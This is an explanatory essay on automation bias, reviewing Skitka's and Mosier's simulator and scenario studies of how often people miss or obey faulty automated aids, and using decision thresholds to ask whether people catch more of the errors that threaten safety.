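# Automation errors that go undetected: do people catch more of the errors that threaten safety?

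## What an undetected automation error is, and why its consequences might matter

Pilots, doctors and power-plant operators work with automated aids, which are devices and programs that watch instruments, carry out instructions or recommend what to do next. The aids are usually right, but sometimes one gives wrong advice, carries out an instruction wrongly or fails to report something it should. The person working with it then has to notice the error, and often does not. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on how often people miss these automation errors, and why. Whether people catch more of the dangerous errors is a separate question that is harder to answer than it seems.

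An airliner's flight computer that loads instructions from air traffic control might set the wrong radio frequency on one flight and the wrong altitude on another. The wrong frequency will probably delay the crew by a minute while they call, get no answer, and look up the right one. The wrong altitude could put the aircraft where another aircraft is flying. In both cases the cockpit displays show the value the computer set, and the crew can compare it with the instruction. Which of the two errors is a pilot more likely to catch?

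Crews could easily catch a harmless error in the radio frequency more often than an error in the altitude, for reasons unrelated to harm. A wrong frequency tends to come to light without any checking, because the radio stays quiet. Pilots know that altitude matters more and may look at it more often for that reason, but they don't know when either number is wrong, and a wrong number looks much like a right one.

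### Omission, commission and over-reliance

*Automation*, a report on five studies that the psychologist Linda Skitka wrote for NASA, uses the term "omission error" for cases in which people fail to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. For example, a crew might keep flying at the wrong altitude because the computer gave no warning. A person makes a commission error by doing what the aid directs without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An example is a pilot who follows a navigation instruction while the flight instruments show it to be wrong.

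Both can be signs of automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, take the standard definition from a 1998 study of pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People rely on the aid's output, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for themselves. The term applies only when contrary evidence was available, so a pilot who followed a bad instruction was not showing automation bias if nothing on the panel contradicted it. Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude operators whose workload left no reasonable time to check.

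They also divide the bias by what the person knew. In weak automation bias, the person never consults the contrary evidence, though it is readily available. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the evidence and follows the aid anyway. Danger could therefore lead people to check the evidence, or lead those who have already checked it to believe the instrument over the computer. An experiment that finds one of these effects doesn't show whether the other occurs.

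Complacency is closely related to the weak form. A complacent operator assumes that all is well and monitors the aid less than its reliability warrants. This can go on for months without harm if the aid works, whereas automation bias shows only when the aid is wrong and somebody acts, or fails to act, on its output.

Researchers who study advice from AI systems more often speak of over-reliance and under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An experimenter has to measure both. Someone who rejects everything an aid recommends will catch all of its errors and get no use from it, so a high rate of caught errors means little until one also knows how much good advice the person threw away. (Signal detection theory, a way of separating the ability to tell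 good advice from bad from a general readiness to reject advice, exists for this sort of problem.)

### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka's first study tested whether aids contribute to the misses or whether an inattentive person would have overlooked the same events anyway. In a simple flight simulator, 80 undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol lined up with a moving target, the task that demanded the most constant attention. At the same time, they had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

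Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed a prompt when they needed to act. Of the 100 events in a session, the aid gave a correct prompt for 88, no prompt for 6 and a wrong directive for 6. Skitka told these students beforehand that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Of the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups saw the same events on the same gauges and map, so general carelessness cannot explain the difference.

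The report's discussion section wrongly puts the aided students' accuracy on these six events at 65%. They missed an average of 2.44 of the 6, so they caught 59%. The 65% probably comes from the result for the six wrong directives, on which the students made an average of 3.92 commission errors, or 65%. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment in a journal in 1999, and Aviation Today's account of that article says that students missed 41% of unprompted events with the aid and 3% without it, and made errors on 65% of false prompts. The report's own totals also support the 59% figure. The aided students responded correctly to 83.03 of the 88 events with good prompts, caught 3.56 unprompted events and resisted 2.08 wrong directives. These add up to 88.67, the overall score that Skitka gives.

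Students without the aid did worse overall, getting 83.68 events right out of 100, so by a simple count the aid did more good than harm. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the events it got wrong. But this count gives every event the same weight. If each event the aid got wrong had mattered twice as much as each of the others, students would have been better off without the aid, unless the extra importance had also made them check more. The experiment does not show whether it would have, because Skitka did not vary how much the events mattered.

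The aided students believed on average that the aid reported about 81% of events, when it reported 94%. They relied on it to monitor the gauges even though they underestimated it, so blind faith does not explain the misses.

The obvious remedies also did little. In a second study, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs, and varied their training and whether the word "Verify" appeared with each directive. Neither a second crew member nor the reminder made a difference to either kind of error. Students whose training explained omission and commission errors made fewer commission errors (2.59 out of 6, against 3.84 after the ordinary training), but they missed as many unprompted events as everyone else. For danger to make people look at what the aid has left out, it would have to work better than direct instruction did.

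The problem also occurs among professionals and with newer technology. Airline pilots in simulators missed events that their automated aids had failed to report. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale for breast X-rays. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. These are commission errors on a task where a mistake can mean a missed cancer, so a serious subject is not enough to prevent them.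 It may still reduce them, but testing that would require comparing these ratings with ratings of something less serious.

### When a check is worth making

There is a respectable reason to expect that danger should matter. Checking takes time, and attention that other work needs, so nobody can check everything. Let p be the chance that the aid is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error if there is one, L the loss if the error goes uncaught, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. A check pays when

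p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. A check prevents the loss L only if there is an error and the check finds it.

Suppose that the aid is wrong 6% of the time, roughly the rate at which Skitka's aid left events unreported, and that a check reveals nine errors in ten and takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. For a minor item, with a loss of 10, the left side is 0.06 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.54, which is less than 1, so checking is not worthwhile. For a serious item, with a loss of 1,000, it is 54, so checking is well worth the effort. The threshold is a loss of about 18.5. If the loss from a wrong frequency is below the threshold and the loss from a wrong altitude is above it, a pilot who follows the rule will check altitudes but not frequencies, and so will catch more of the dangerous errors.

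The other terms can cancel this effect. If the aid is wrong only once in a thousand times, the dividing line rises to a loss of about 1,100, and the serious item in the example is no longer worth checking. A very reliable aid can make it reasonable to leave quite dangerous items unchecked. If the cockpit has no independent source to compare the aid with, d is zero and a check achieves nothing, however large the loss.

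The rule simplifies a real operator's choice. It assumes that an error has no consequences once someone has caught it, that checks never raise false alarms, and that people compare a small certain loss with a large unlikely one by expected value. It also describes which choice would be best, and people may choose differently. At best, they act on their own estimate of each quantity.

Skitka's data weakly support the idea that such estimates matter. The more often students thought the aid had given wrong directives, the fewer errors they made, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. (Skitka writes the opposite, that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table are negative.) The support is weak because students who caught more of the aid's failures would naturally report more of them afterwards.

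Another of her results fits the rule less well. If the aided students skipped the gauges to save effort, they should have tracked the target better or found the session easier. They were much less accurate on the unprompted events, yet they did not track the target significantly better than the other students and found the session just as difficult. It seems more likely that their attention lapsed than that they chose to save effort, and a lapse of attention may not depend on L at all.

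### Three meanings of "consequence"

Experimenters trying to vary the consequences of an error have varied three different things. The first is event importance, which is how much the affected item matters to safety in general. For example, altitude matters more than radio frequency on every flight, even when nothing goes wrong. The second is the safety consequence, which is the physical harm a particular error would cause if nobody caught it. The third is personal stakes, which are what the decision-maker could gain or lose, such as a bonus or a reprimand.

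The importance of an item, the danger an error in it creates, and what the person stands to lose often differ. Altitude is an important item, but an error of a few feet would do no harm. A wrong radio frequency could be disastrous if the controller is trying to warn the crew of a collision at that moment, even though frequency is a less important item. An online participant who loses fifty cents for a wrong answer has something at stake, though nobody is in danger.

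They also differ in when a person can know them, which complicates the simple expectation. A pilot can know before take-off that altitude is important, and can know about the bonus too. But nobody can respond to the harm an error would do before noticing the error. Until then, a pilot who is about to level off 1,000 feet too low does not know that anything is wrong. The L that can prompt a check is therefore a general estimate of how bad mistakes about this kind of item tend to be. If people do catch more of the errors that would have been harmful, and the items were equally important, then something other than the harm must have drawn their attention. Often it will be the size of the error, because a large deviation is both more dangerous and easier to see.

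Commission errors complicate this slightly because the user can read the advice. A doctor who sees a recommendation for ten times the usual dose can tell that following it would be dangerous if it is wrong, before knowing that it is wrong. But such a dose is also conspicuous, so the doctor may stop because it looks odd rather than because it could harm the patient.

Researchers use personal stakes largely for practical reasons. They cannot put patients or passengers at risk to see whether participants become more attentive, but they can easily pay participants for being right. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that used objective metrics to measure whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty of them tested novices, and the most common subjects were education, business and leisure. A bonus resembles event importance in that people know about it beforehand and can decide to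 check more because of it. But it is an assumption that the prospect of losing money affects people in the same way as the prospect of injuring someone, and experiments with bonuses cannot test it.

### Mediation and moderation

Reviews often say that consequences "mediate" automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, write that its degree "is mediated by a variety of factors", including the perceived criticality of events. In statistics, the word has a narrower meaning: a mediator is a step between cause and effect. If having an aid leads people to look at their gauges less, and they miss events as a result, then looking is the mediator. Skitka's experiment suggests this chain but doesn't show the middle step, because she recorded which buttons the students pressed and not where they looked.

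A moderator is a variable that changes the size of an effect. Most studies of whether consequences matter test whether importance is a moderator, that is, whether an aid causes fewer misses when the item is important than when it is not. Two sets of invented figures show what such a test requires.

| Share of errors missed | Radio frequency | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, without an aid | 3% | 3% |
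| Case A, with an aid | 40% | 20% |
| Case B, without an aid | 25% | 5% |
| Case B, with an aid | 45% | 25% |

In both cases, people with an aid miss 20 percentage points fewer altitude errors than frequency errors. In case A the aid adds 37 points to the misses for frequencies and only 17 for altitudes, so importance moderates its effect. In case B it adds 20 points to each. People there are simply better at spotting wrong altitudes, perhaps because the altitude display is larger, and the aid harms their performance equally on both items. In the usual notation,

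misses = b₀ + b₁ × aid + b₂ × importance + b₃ × (aid × importance)

where "aid" is 1 with an aid and 0 without, and "importance" is 1 for altitude and 0 for frequency. Moderation is the last coefficient, b₃, which is −20 points in case A and zero in case B.

An experiment in which everyone has an aid yields only the second and fourth rows of the table, where the cases look alike. It can still show that people miss fewer of the important errors, which is useful to anyone who has to fly with the aid, but it cannot show that the importance is the reason. Skitka's study included a group without an aid, but she did not assign different levels of danger to its events, which were gauge readings and map markers, so it measures b₁ but not b₃.

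## Airline pilots in simulators: which errors they missed

If danger makes anyone more careful with an automated aid, it should be airline pilots, who know which wrong numbers can lead to deaths and are trained where to look. Students who press buttons when a symbol passes a triangle have little reason to care which events they miss.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports on simulated flights by pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens have replaced most of the separate dials. The pilots could make both omission and commission errors on these flights. Aviation Today describes trials by the same group in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400.

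Writers sometimes cite the 1998 study for the claim that pilots mostly missed errors that did not affect flight safety. The researchers did not set out to test this. They manipulated accountability, or how far the pilots expected to answer for their performance. Danger varied only because some failures are worse than others. The claim therefore has to rest on comparing the failures afterwards, and the abstract does not list it among the findings.

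Such a comparison can still be informative, but it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 24 pilots each encounter one wrong altitude and one wrong radio frequency, and that 12 miss the altitude while 16 miss the frequency. If eight pilots missed both, then eight missed only the frequency and four missed only the altitude. The pilots who missed both or neither cannot show which error was easier to catch, so the comparison depends on the other 12. If the two errors were equally easy to miss, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would still occur about 39% of the time.

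Testing more pilots would solve that problem, but it would not add any failures. If a flight contains three failures ranked by danger, the miss rates have a one-in-six chance of falling in the expected order by luck. Each failure also involves a particular instrument, so testing even a thousand pilots would not show whether the miss rates differed because of the danger or the display.

### The false engine fire

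The most striking result in the pilot trials is evidence against the idea that people catch more of the errors that threaten safety. The researchers programmed the aircraft's alerting system, which displays engine readings and warnings to the crew, to announce an engine fire that did not exist. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them before the flights that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

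This was a commission error on one of the most serious warnings a pilot can receive. It does not follow that the pilots ignored the danger. They may have shut down the engine because of it. Leaving a burning engine running is much worse than shutting down a healthy one, at least if the aircraft can fly safely on the others. Let q be the chance that the warning is true, F the loss from leaving a burning engine running and S the loss from shutting down a healthy one. A pilot who has to decide on the warning alone should shut the engine down when

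q × F > (1 − q) × S

If F is 100 times S, this holds whenever q is above about 1%, so it would make sense to obey even a warning system that is usually wrong.

The pilots did not have to decide on the warning alone, however, because they could look at the other five indicators first. Checking costs some effort, c, and if the fire is real it also costs a delay, whose expected harm is D. If the check always reveals the truth, it is worth making before the shutdown when

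(1 − q) × S > c + q × D

If the warning is right 95% of the time, S is 100 and c is 1, the left side is 5, and checking is worthwhile only if D is below about 4.2. A faster-spreading fire raises D, which makes the check harder to justify. A greater possible loss is a reason to look for an unreported problem, but when there is a warning, it can also be a reason to act before looking.

On a questionnaire after the trial, the pilots indicated that the alerting system's message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they can't be defended on the grounds that they had a policy of shutting down first and checking later. Either the pressure of the moment changed their judgement, or they thought they had the confirmation they needed.

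Some evidence supports the second possibility. Mosier and colleagues report that when pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. For the fire, they recalled confirming signs that the simulator had never shown them.

These false memories make it hard to say what went wrong. One pilot may have shut down the engine without looking at the other indicators, and later assumed that they agreed with the warning. Another may have glanced at them and seen the readings they expected from a fire. A third may have seen normal readings, trusted the warning over them, and later forgotten the conflict. The first pilot showed weak automation bias, the third showed strong bias, and the second falls somewhere between. All three could sincerely give the same account afterwards, so interviews can't distinguish them, but recordings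 of where pilots looked would at least separate the first from the others.

Aviation Today also cites an earlier comparison by other researchers, in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. The article presents this as further evidence of errors with automated aids. If the shutdown was a mistake, the comparison adds to the false-fire result because it includes people who worked without the automation. It suggests that the gravity of an engine emergency does not by itself make pilots shut engines down, and that how they receive the information matters a great deal.

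### Does importance help only with omission errors?

Importance may protect people against omission errors but not against commission errors, which would reconcile the false fire warning with the claim about harmless errors. This is plausible because when the aid gives no warning, a pilot will find the problem only by looking at the right instrument, and pilots have reason to look at important instruments more often. A false warning has already drawn the pilot's attention, so the importance of its subject mostly adds urgency.

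Self-doubt could add to this. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may feel behind, and so may be slow to suspect a fault in the hardware or software. For example, a pilot who has not looked at the engine readings for several minutes is poorly placed to judge that a computer's fire warning is false.

But people make more commission errors than omission errors even when both involve equally important events. In her first student experiment, Skitka spread the missing prompts and the wrong directives equally over the same three types of event. The students followed 65% of the wrong directives (commission errors) and missed 41% of the unprompted events (omission errors). In her second experiment, the figures were 54% and 31%.

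Part of the gap comes from the scoring. In the first experiment, Skitka counted an omission error only if a student did not respond at all, because even pressing the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. She counted a commission error whenever the response matched the aid's directive. A stricter rule for omission errors would have raised their number and narrowed the gap, though probably not by much, since students without the aid missed very few of the same events.

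Pilots did badly on a false fire warning and may have done better on some unreported problems, but the false warning might have been harder to resist whatever it concerned. These results therefore don't show that importance affects the two kinds of error differently. A fair test would include a false warning about something minor, such as a fault in the cabin lighting, and an unreported problem with an engine. Importance would have made no difference to commission errors if pilots resisted the minor warning and the fire warning equally often, and would have made those errors more common if pilots resisted the minor warning more often.

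### Crews and event importance

Airliners have two pilots, but in Skitka's second experiment, having a partner made no significant difference. A partner would be expected to help, because if two people each miss 31% of unreported events independently, both will miss only about 10%.

Besides watching for events, the co-pilot in that experiment had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, meant to stand for a real co-pilot's other work. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up. But the larger difficulty is probably that the two people did not miss events independently. They had the same aid, and when it stayed silent, both had the same reason not to look.

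Research on groups gives reasons to expect either result. Skitka cites experiments in which people performed familiar tasks better when others were present, and others in which people made less effort when they shared responsibility. In one experiment on shared responsibility, three-person groups watching a computer screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many detection errors as people working alone. That task is much like monitoring a cockpit for something the computer has missed.

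Results from students may not apply to trained crews, because airline pilots learn to divide the work and to challenge each other. NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots, and the problem persisted. All of the pilots flew in two-person crews, so the simulation alone could not show whether crews made fewer of these errors than solo pilots would have.

In their 1998 and 2001 work on crews and solo pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that the two best predictors of performance were the importance of the event and how well the pilots had done on a baseline control flight. This is the most direct evidence from the cockpit that importance matters, and it is what we would expect from the rule about worthwhile checks.

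The result for the control flight means that some pilots were consistently better than others. This fits Skitka's suggestion to Aviation Today that some people may be more vigilant by temperament, but it fits differences in skill or experience equally well. Researchers therefore need to compare important and unimportant events within the same pilots. Otherwise, if careful pilots happened to face more of the important events, importance would seem to improve performance even if it had no effect.

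The strength of the importance result depends on how the events were rated. If the pilots rated them after flying, they might have called an event minor because they had missed it and nothing bad had happened. People who remember fire indications that never appeared could also misremember how much an altitude had mattered to them. Ratings by experts who had not flown the scenarios and did not know the results would avoid these problems. But they would measure something slightly different, because a pilot's own sense of what matters guides where the pilot looks.

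Even perfect ratings would leave importance tied to the instrument. Suppose that a statistical model predicts each response from the event's importance and the pilot's score on the control flight:

performance = a + b × control score + g × importance

A positive g means that pilots did better on the more important events, whatever their usual standard, but not that they would have paid more attention to the same error if it had mattered more. An important item may also have a larger display, a place in the pilot's regular scan or its own checklist step, and g includes these effects. Designers give important items these advantages on purpose, so importance and design are mixed together in any realistic cockpit. Isolating importance would require keeping the instrument and the size of the error the same while changing what the error could lead to. For example, the same wrong altitude could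 sometimes put the aircraft close to other traffic and sometimes leave it in empty sky, with the pilots knowing in advance which kind of airspace they were in.

A single g would also hide any difference between omission and commission errors. If importance made pilots better at finding problems the automation didn't report, but also more willing to obey false warnings, the two effects would partly cancel. The model would need a separate term for each kind of error, and enough events of each kind to estimate both terms.

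### Accountability

Holding people responsible for their decisions gives them a personal stake, so it is an obvious remedy to try when they rely too heavily on a computer. Mark Burdick, one of the researchers on the pilot study, had tested it earlier with Skitka and other colleagues. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), they used social accountability as a "debiasing" measure in two groups and emphasised the subjects who saw themselves as accountable.

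The accountability that Mosier and colleagues imposed on the airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported an internalised sense of accountability for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and less likely to make errors.

The first finding is weaker evidence against accountability than it may seem, because a small experiment can easily miss a moderate effect. Airline pilots are also unusually accountable already, since they answer to employers and regulators and are normally aboard the aircraft themselves. An experimenter can't add much to that, and what the experimenter adds may feel unimportant by comparison. People with less responsibility in their jobs could respond more.

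The second finding came from post hoc analyses, run after the planned comparison showed no significant difference. These analyses grouped pilots by whether they said they felt accountable, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Conscientious pilots, for example, might both check more and describe themselves as accountable, even if feeling accountable doesn't cause more checking. Pilots who remember checking carefully may also conclude that they felt responsible. The study's results on false memories make this possibility more plausible.

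The students in Skitka's study showed a similar pattern. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). This evidence has the same weakness, because Skitka asked them after the session, when they already knew roughly how much they had left to the aid.

Feeling responsible may make people check more without making them focus on the items that threaten safety. A pilot who feels answerable for everything might double-check frequencies as carefully as altitudes, and so catch more errors of every kind without improving more on serious errors than on minor ones. To find out whether accountability increases checking most where the danger is greatest, researchers would have to break down the accountable pilots' checks by the importance of each item.

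## Students choosing between a computer and gauges when the risk is varied

An airliner's most important instruments are usually among its most prominent, so the pilot studies cannot show whether danger itself makes people more careful. With a written scenario, an experimenter can keep the instruments the same and change only the consequences of a mistake. Skitka ran three studies using such scenarios for her 1998 report to NASA, which also contains the experiment comparing students with and without an aid.

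In each scenario, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. The students read what both indicated and how often each was right, and then chose which to follow. Skitka used this design to find out whether people who make commission errors skip the other instruments or read them and dismiss them. She also used it because she suspected that some students in her earlier experiments had followed wrong directives more because they were told to act than because a computer had told them. The gauges in those experiments had generally implied doing nothing.

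She scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The computer and the gauges covered the same range of reliabilities, so students with no preference would average zero.

### Which engine to shut down

Seventy students imagined that they were flying an airliner with two engines when they heard a loud bang, smelled smoke and found the aircraft hard to handle. According to the computer, engine 1 was on fire and the pilot should turn it off. The gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students knew that if they turned off the wrong engine, they might not reach an airport. Each student made the choice 18 times. The computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the nearest airport was either close by or far away. (Parts of the report give the top figure as 99%.)

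The distance to the airport made no difference, with an F value below 0.01. F compares the differences between conditions with the scatter expected from chance, and is around 1 or less when a variable has no effect. The reliability of the computer and of the gauges did make a difference, with F values of 87.79 and 76.79. Students mostly followed the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable.

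The students' average score over all the choices was 0.01, so they had no general preference for the computer. But individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some people systematically prefer gauges and others prefer computers. These preferences may have affected only the choices where the two were equally reliable. The computer was more reliable in 6 of the 18 choices, the gauges were in 6, and they were equal in 6. A student who always followed the more reliable source and chose the computer in every tie would score (6 − 6 + 6) / 18 = 0.33. The same student would score −0.33 by choosing the gauges in every tie.

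### Stopping the car and shutting down the reactor

In the other two scenarios, one source called for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong.

Sixty-nine students imagined driving home late at night in a new luxury car. For some, the car's computer warned that the engine had no oil pressure and was overheating, and told them to stop at once, while the gauges looked normal. For the rest, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found nothing. The danger of stopping depended on where the driver was, which was either a safe, familiar neighbourhood or a part of town known to be unsafe. Driving on with a faulty engine risked the same damage in both places.

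The 61 students in the reactor scenario played shift supervisors at a nuclear power plant. One source indicated that the core was overheating because the coolant had stopped flowing, and the other indicated that all was well. An emergency shutdown would stop energy production and could leave thousands of residents without electricity for hours. This time the danger came from failing to act. In one version of the scenario, leaving an overheating core running would release radioactivity that could harm people nearby, and in the other it would create no health hazard.

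In both studies, students tended to follow whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, they shut the reactor down in 68% of choices when the computer called for it and in 69% when the gauges did. Skitka calls this an action bias.

The strength of students' preference for acting depended on the level of risk. In the car scenario, the interaction between risk and action had an F value of 13.76, and a value that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Students in the safe neighbourhood tended to stop when either source told them to, even the less reliable one, but those in the unsafe neighbourhood showed no preference for stopping or driving on.

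In the reactor scenario, the interaction was weaker (F = 6.24). The report gives the probability of such a result by chance as below 1%, but for a study of this size it is about 1.5%. Students preferred to shut the reactor down in both versions, and more strongly when the public was in danger. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published figures imply that students shut it down in about 74% of choices with a health hazard and about 63% without one.

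In the reactor scenario, danger made students more willing to shut down, whichever source recommended it. Risk had no significant effect of its own because, given the scoring, such an effect would have meant that danger made students trust the computer more, or less, than the gauges.

### A threshold for acting

The rule that applied to the pilots' false fire warning also explains why risk mattered in two scenarios and not in the third. Let P be the probability of a real problem, C(miss) the cost of ignoring one and C(false alarm) the cost of acting needlessly. Acting is the better choice when

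P × C(miss) > (1 − P) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

P > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

The threshold depends on how much worse each mistake is than the right choice would have been in the same situation. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm by this measure, the threshold is 50%, and if a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

The rule is well known in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, which gives the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating are equally good. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when they think it fairly unlikely, because it can kill and needs quick action. By contrast, they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

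In the airplane scenario, both options were actions, because the students had to turn off one engine or the other. If W is the harm from turning off the wrong engine, they should turn off engine 1 when the chance that it is the damaged one exceeds W / (W + W), or 50%. A more distant airport increases W equally for both engines, so the threshold stays at 50%. With no other information, the more reliable source is more likely to be right, so the best policy is to follow it wherever the airport is. The students did this. The result therefore isn't evidence that people ignore danger, because someone who cared only about danger would have made the same choices.

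This assumes that the two mistakes are equally bad. Leaving a burning engine running might be worse than leaving a failing one running, which would move the threshold away from 50%. Even then, the distance to the airport would matter only if it made one mistake worse by a larger factor than the other.

The car is slightly more complicated, because stopping in an unsafe neighbourhood is dangerous whether or not the engine is faulty. If P is the probability of a fault, S the loss from stopping, and M the damage from driving on with a faulty engine, stopping is worthwhile when P × M > S, so the threshold for P is S / M. If M is 100, and S is 10 in the safe neighbourhood and 60 in the unsafe one, the thresholds are 10% and 60%. A driver who thinks there is a 50% chance of a fault should then stop in the safe neighbourhood and drive on in the unsafe one.

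The students' choices moved only partly in that direction, since in the unsafe neighbourhood they were as willing to stop as to drive on. They may have differed in how dangerous they imagined the neighbourhood to be. Some may have thought they would be stranded there anyway if the engine failed a few streets later.

### Was it irrational to follow the less reliable source?

Skitka describes stopping the car because the less reliable source indicated it as "a less rational choice from a reliability point of view". She also concludes that decisions in such settings are "far less rationally based than many people may suppose". In both cases she treats following the more reliable source as the rational choice. That is correct in the airplane scenario, where the threshold is 50%, but it can be wrong when one mistake is worse than the other.

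Suppose that the reactor's computer, which is right 80% of the time, says to shut down, and that the gauges, which are right 90% of the time, show nothing wrong. Assume that each source is equally reliable whether or not there is a problem, that their errors are independent, and that before either gave a reading, a problem was as likely as not. If the core is overheating, the chance of getting these two readings is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If it isn't, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability of a real problem is therefore

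0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31

The gauges are probably right, but there is still a 31% chance that the core is overheating. Shutting down is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, shutting down is better once the chance of overheating exceeds 1/11, or 9%, so a supervisor who accepts a 31% chance is taking far too big a risk.

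The answer changes if problems are rare. If the chance of an overheating core was 1% before the readings, it is about 0.4% after them, well below the 9% threshold. A shutdown would be a mistake unless a miss were more than about 220 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives the probability of a real problem in the reactor scenario when the computer calls for a shutdown and the gauges show nothing wrong, for each combination of reliabilities.

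| Computer right | Gauges right | Problem as likely as not beforehand | 1% chance beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 31% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 80% | 69% | 2.2% |

With a threshold of 9%, a supervisor should shut the reactor down in every row if the prior chance of a problem was 50%, and in no row if it was 1%. The scenario did not give this prior chance, so we can't call the students' choices irrational without knowing what chance they assumed. Real reactors rarely overheat, but people who read a short story about a reactor and an alarm may reasonably suppose that the story mentions the alarm because a problem is likely.

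The stated reliabilities are also ambiguous. If a fault is present 1% of the time, gauges that never registered a fault would still be right 99% of the time, but their normal readings would not help a student tell whether there was a fault. A student who suspected that the gauges were better at confirming normal operation than at detecting faults would have had good reason to follow the computer.

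Students may have responded too little to the danger. Adding a release of radioactivity should make missing a real problem many times worse, yet it raised the share of shutdowns only from about 63% to 74%. If students thought a problem was as likely as not, nearly all of them should have shut the reactor down when the public was at risk, and if they thought one very unlikely, few should have done so when nobody was at risk. The in-between rates could come from students holding different beliefs about how likely a problem was, or from people weighing danger only roughly.

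The students' preference for shutting down the reactor even without a health hazard is weak evidence of a bias towards action for its own sake. An overheating core could wreck an expensive reactor, and the students may have thought that worse than a blackout of a few hours. A test for such a bias would need a scenario in which a needless shutdown is as bad as a missed fault.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance using payoffs as well as reliability. When an AI disagrees with people, they over-rely on it only if they follow it more often than a rational decision-maker would with the same information and payoffs. If we treat the gauges as the student's own opinion, assume even odds and count a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, a rational supervisor would follow every call from the computer to shut down. Students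 who followed 68% of such calls therefore relied on it too little. The same supervisor would never accept the computer's all-clear when the gauges showed a problem. Students accepted it in 31% of choices, so there they relied on the computer too much.

Guo and colleagues also measure mistakes by the payoff people lose through them. This helps with six choices in the airplane scenario that are ties, because the computer and the gauges are equally reliable and neither engine is more suspect than the other. In these choices, following the computer every time, never or half the time gives the same expected payoff. A strong preference for computers would therefore look like bias without lowering the expected payoff.

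Doctors also seem to shift their choices in the direction that the threshold predicts. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians. In one set of cases, the patient had a 50% chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and fewer respondents chose to treat as the benefits of treatment shrank relative to its harms. But the survey had stated that treatment was justified above a certain probability, so it doesn't show what they would have done unprompted. A model that combined the threshold calculation with intuitive reactions, including anticipated regret, explained their choices better than the calculation alone. Skitka similarly suggests that her students may have acted because they imagined that otherwise "something horrible will happen".

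Whether or not the students calculated, a lower threshold for acting makes omission errors rarer and commission errors more common. Suppose the core is overheating and the computer has missed it. A supervisor who is readier to act because the public is in danger will believe the gauges and shut down, avoiding an omission error. If the computer instead gives a false alarm, the same supervisor will obey it and make a commission error. The lower threshold doesn't make anyone better at telling a real problem from a false alarm. Danger may also have lowered the threshold for the pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

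### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

Skitka used the scenarios mainly to find out why people make commission errors, in which they follow a computer's wrong directives. If people make these errors because they discount other instruments in favour of a computer, they should still prefer the computer when both sources are in plain view. Participants showed no such preference, with average scores of 0.01 for the airplane, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. She concluded that people make the errors because they fail to look for contrary evidence, a process she calls "short-circuited analysis". She found this encouraging because it is easier for designers to make other readings more prominent than to change how people value them.

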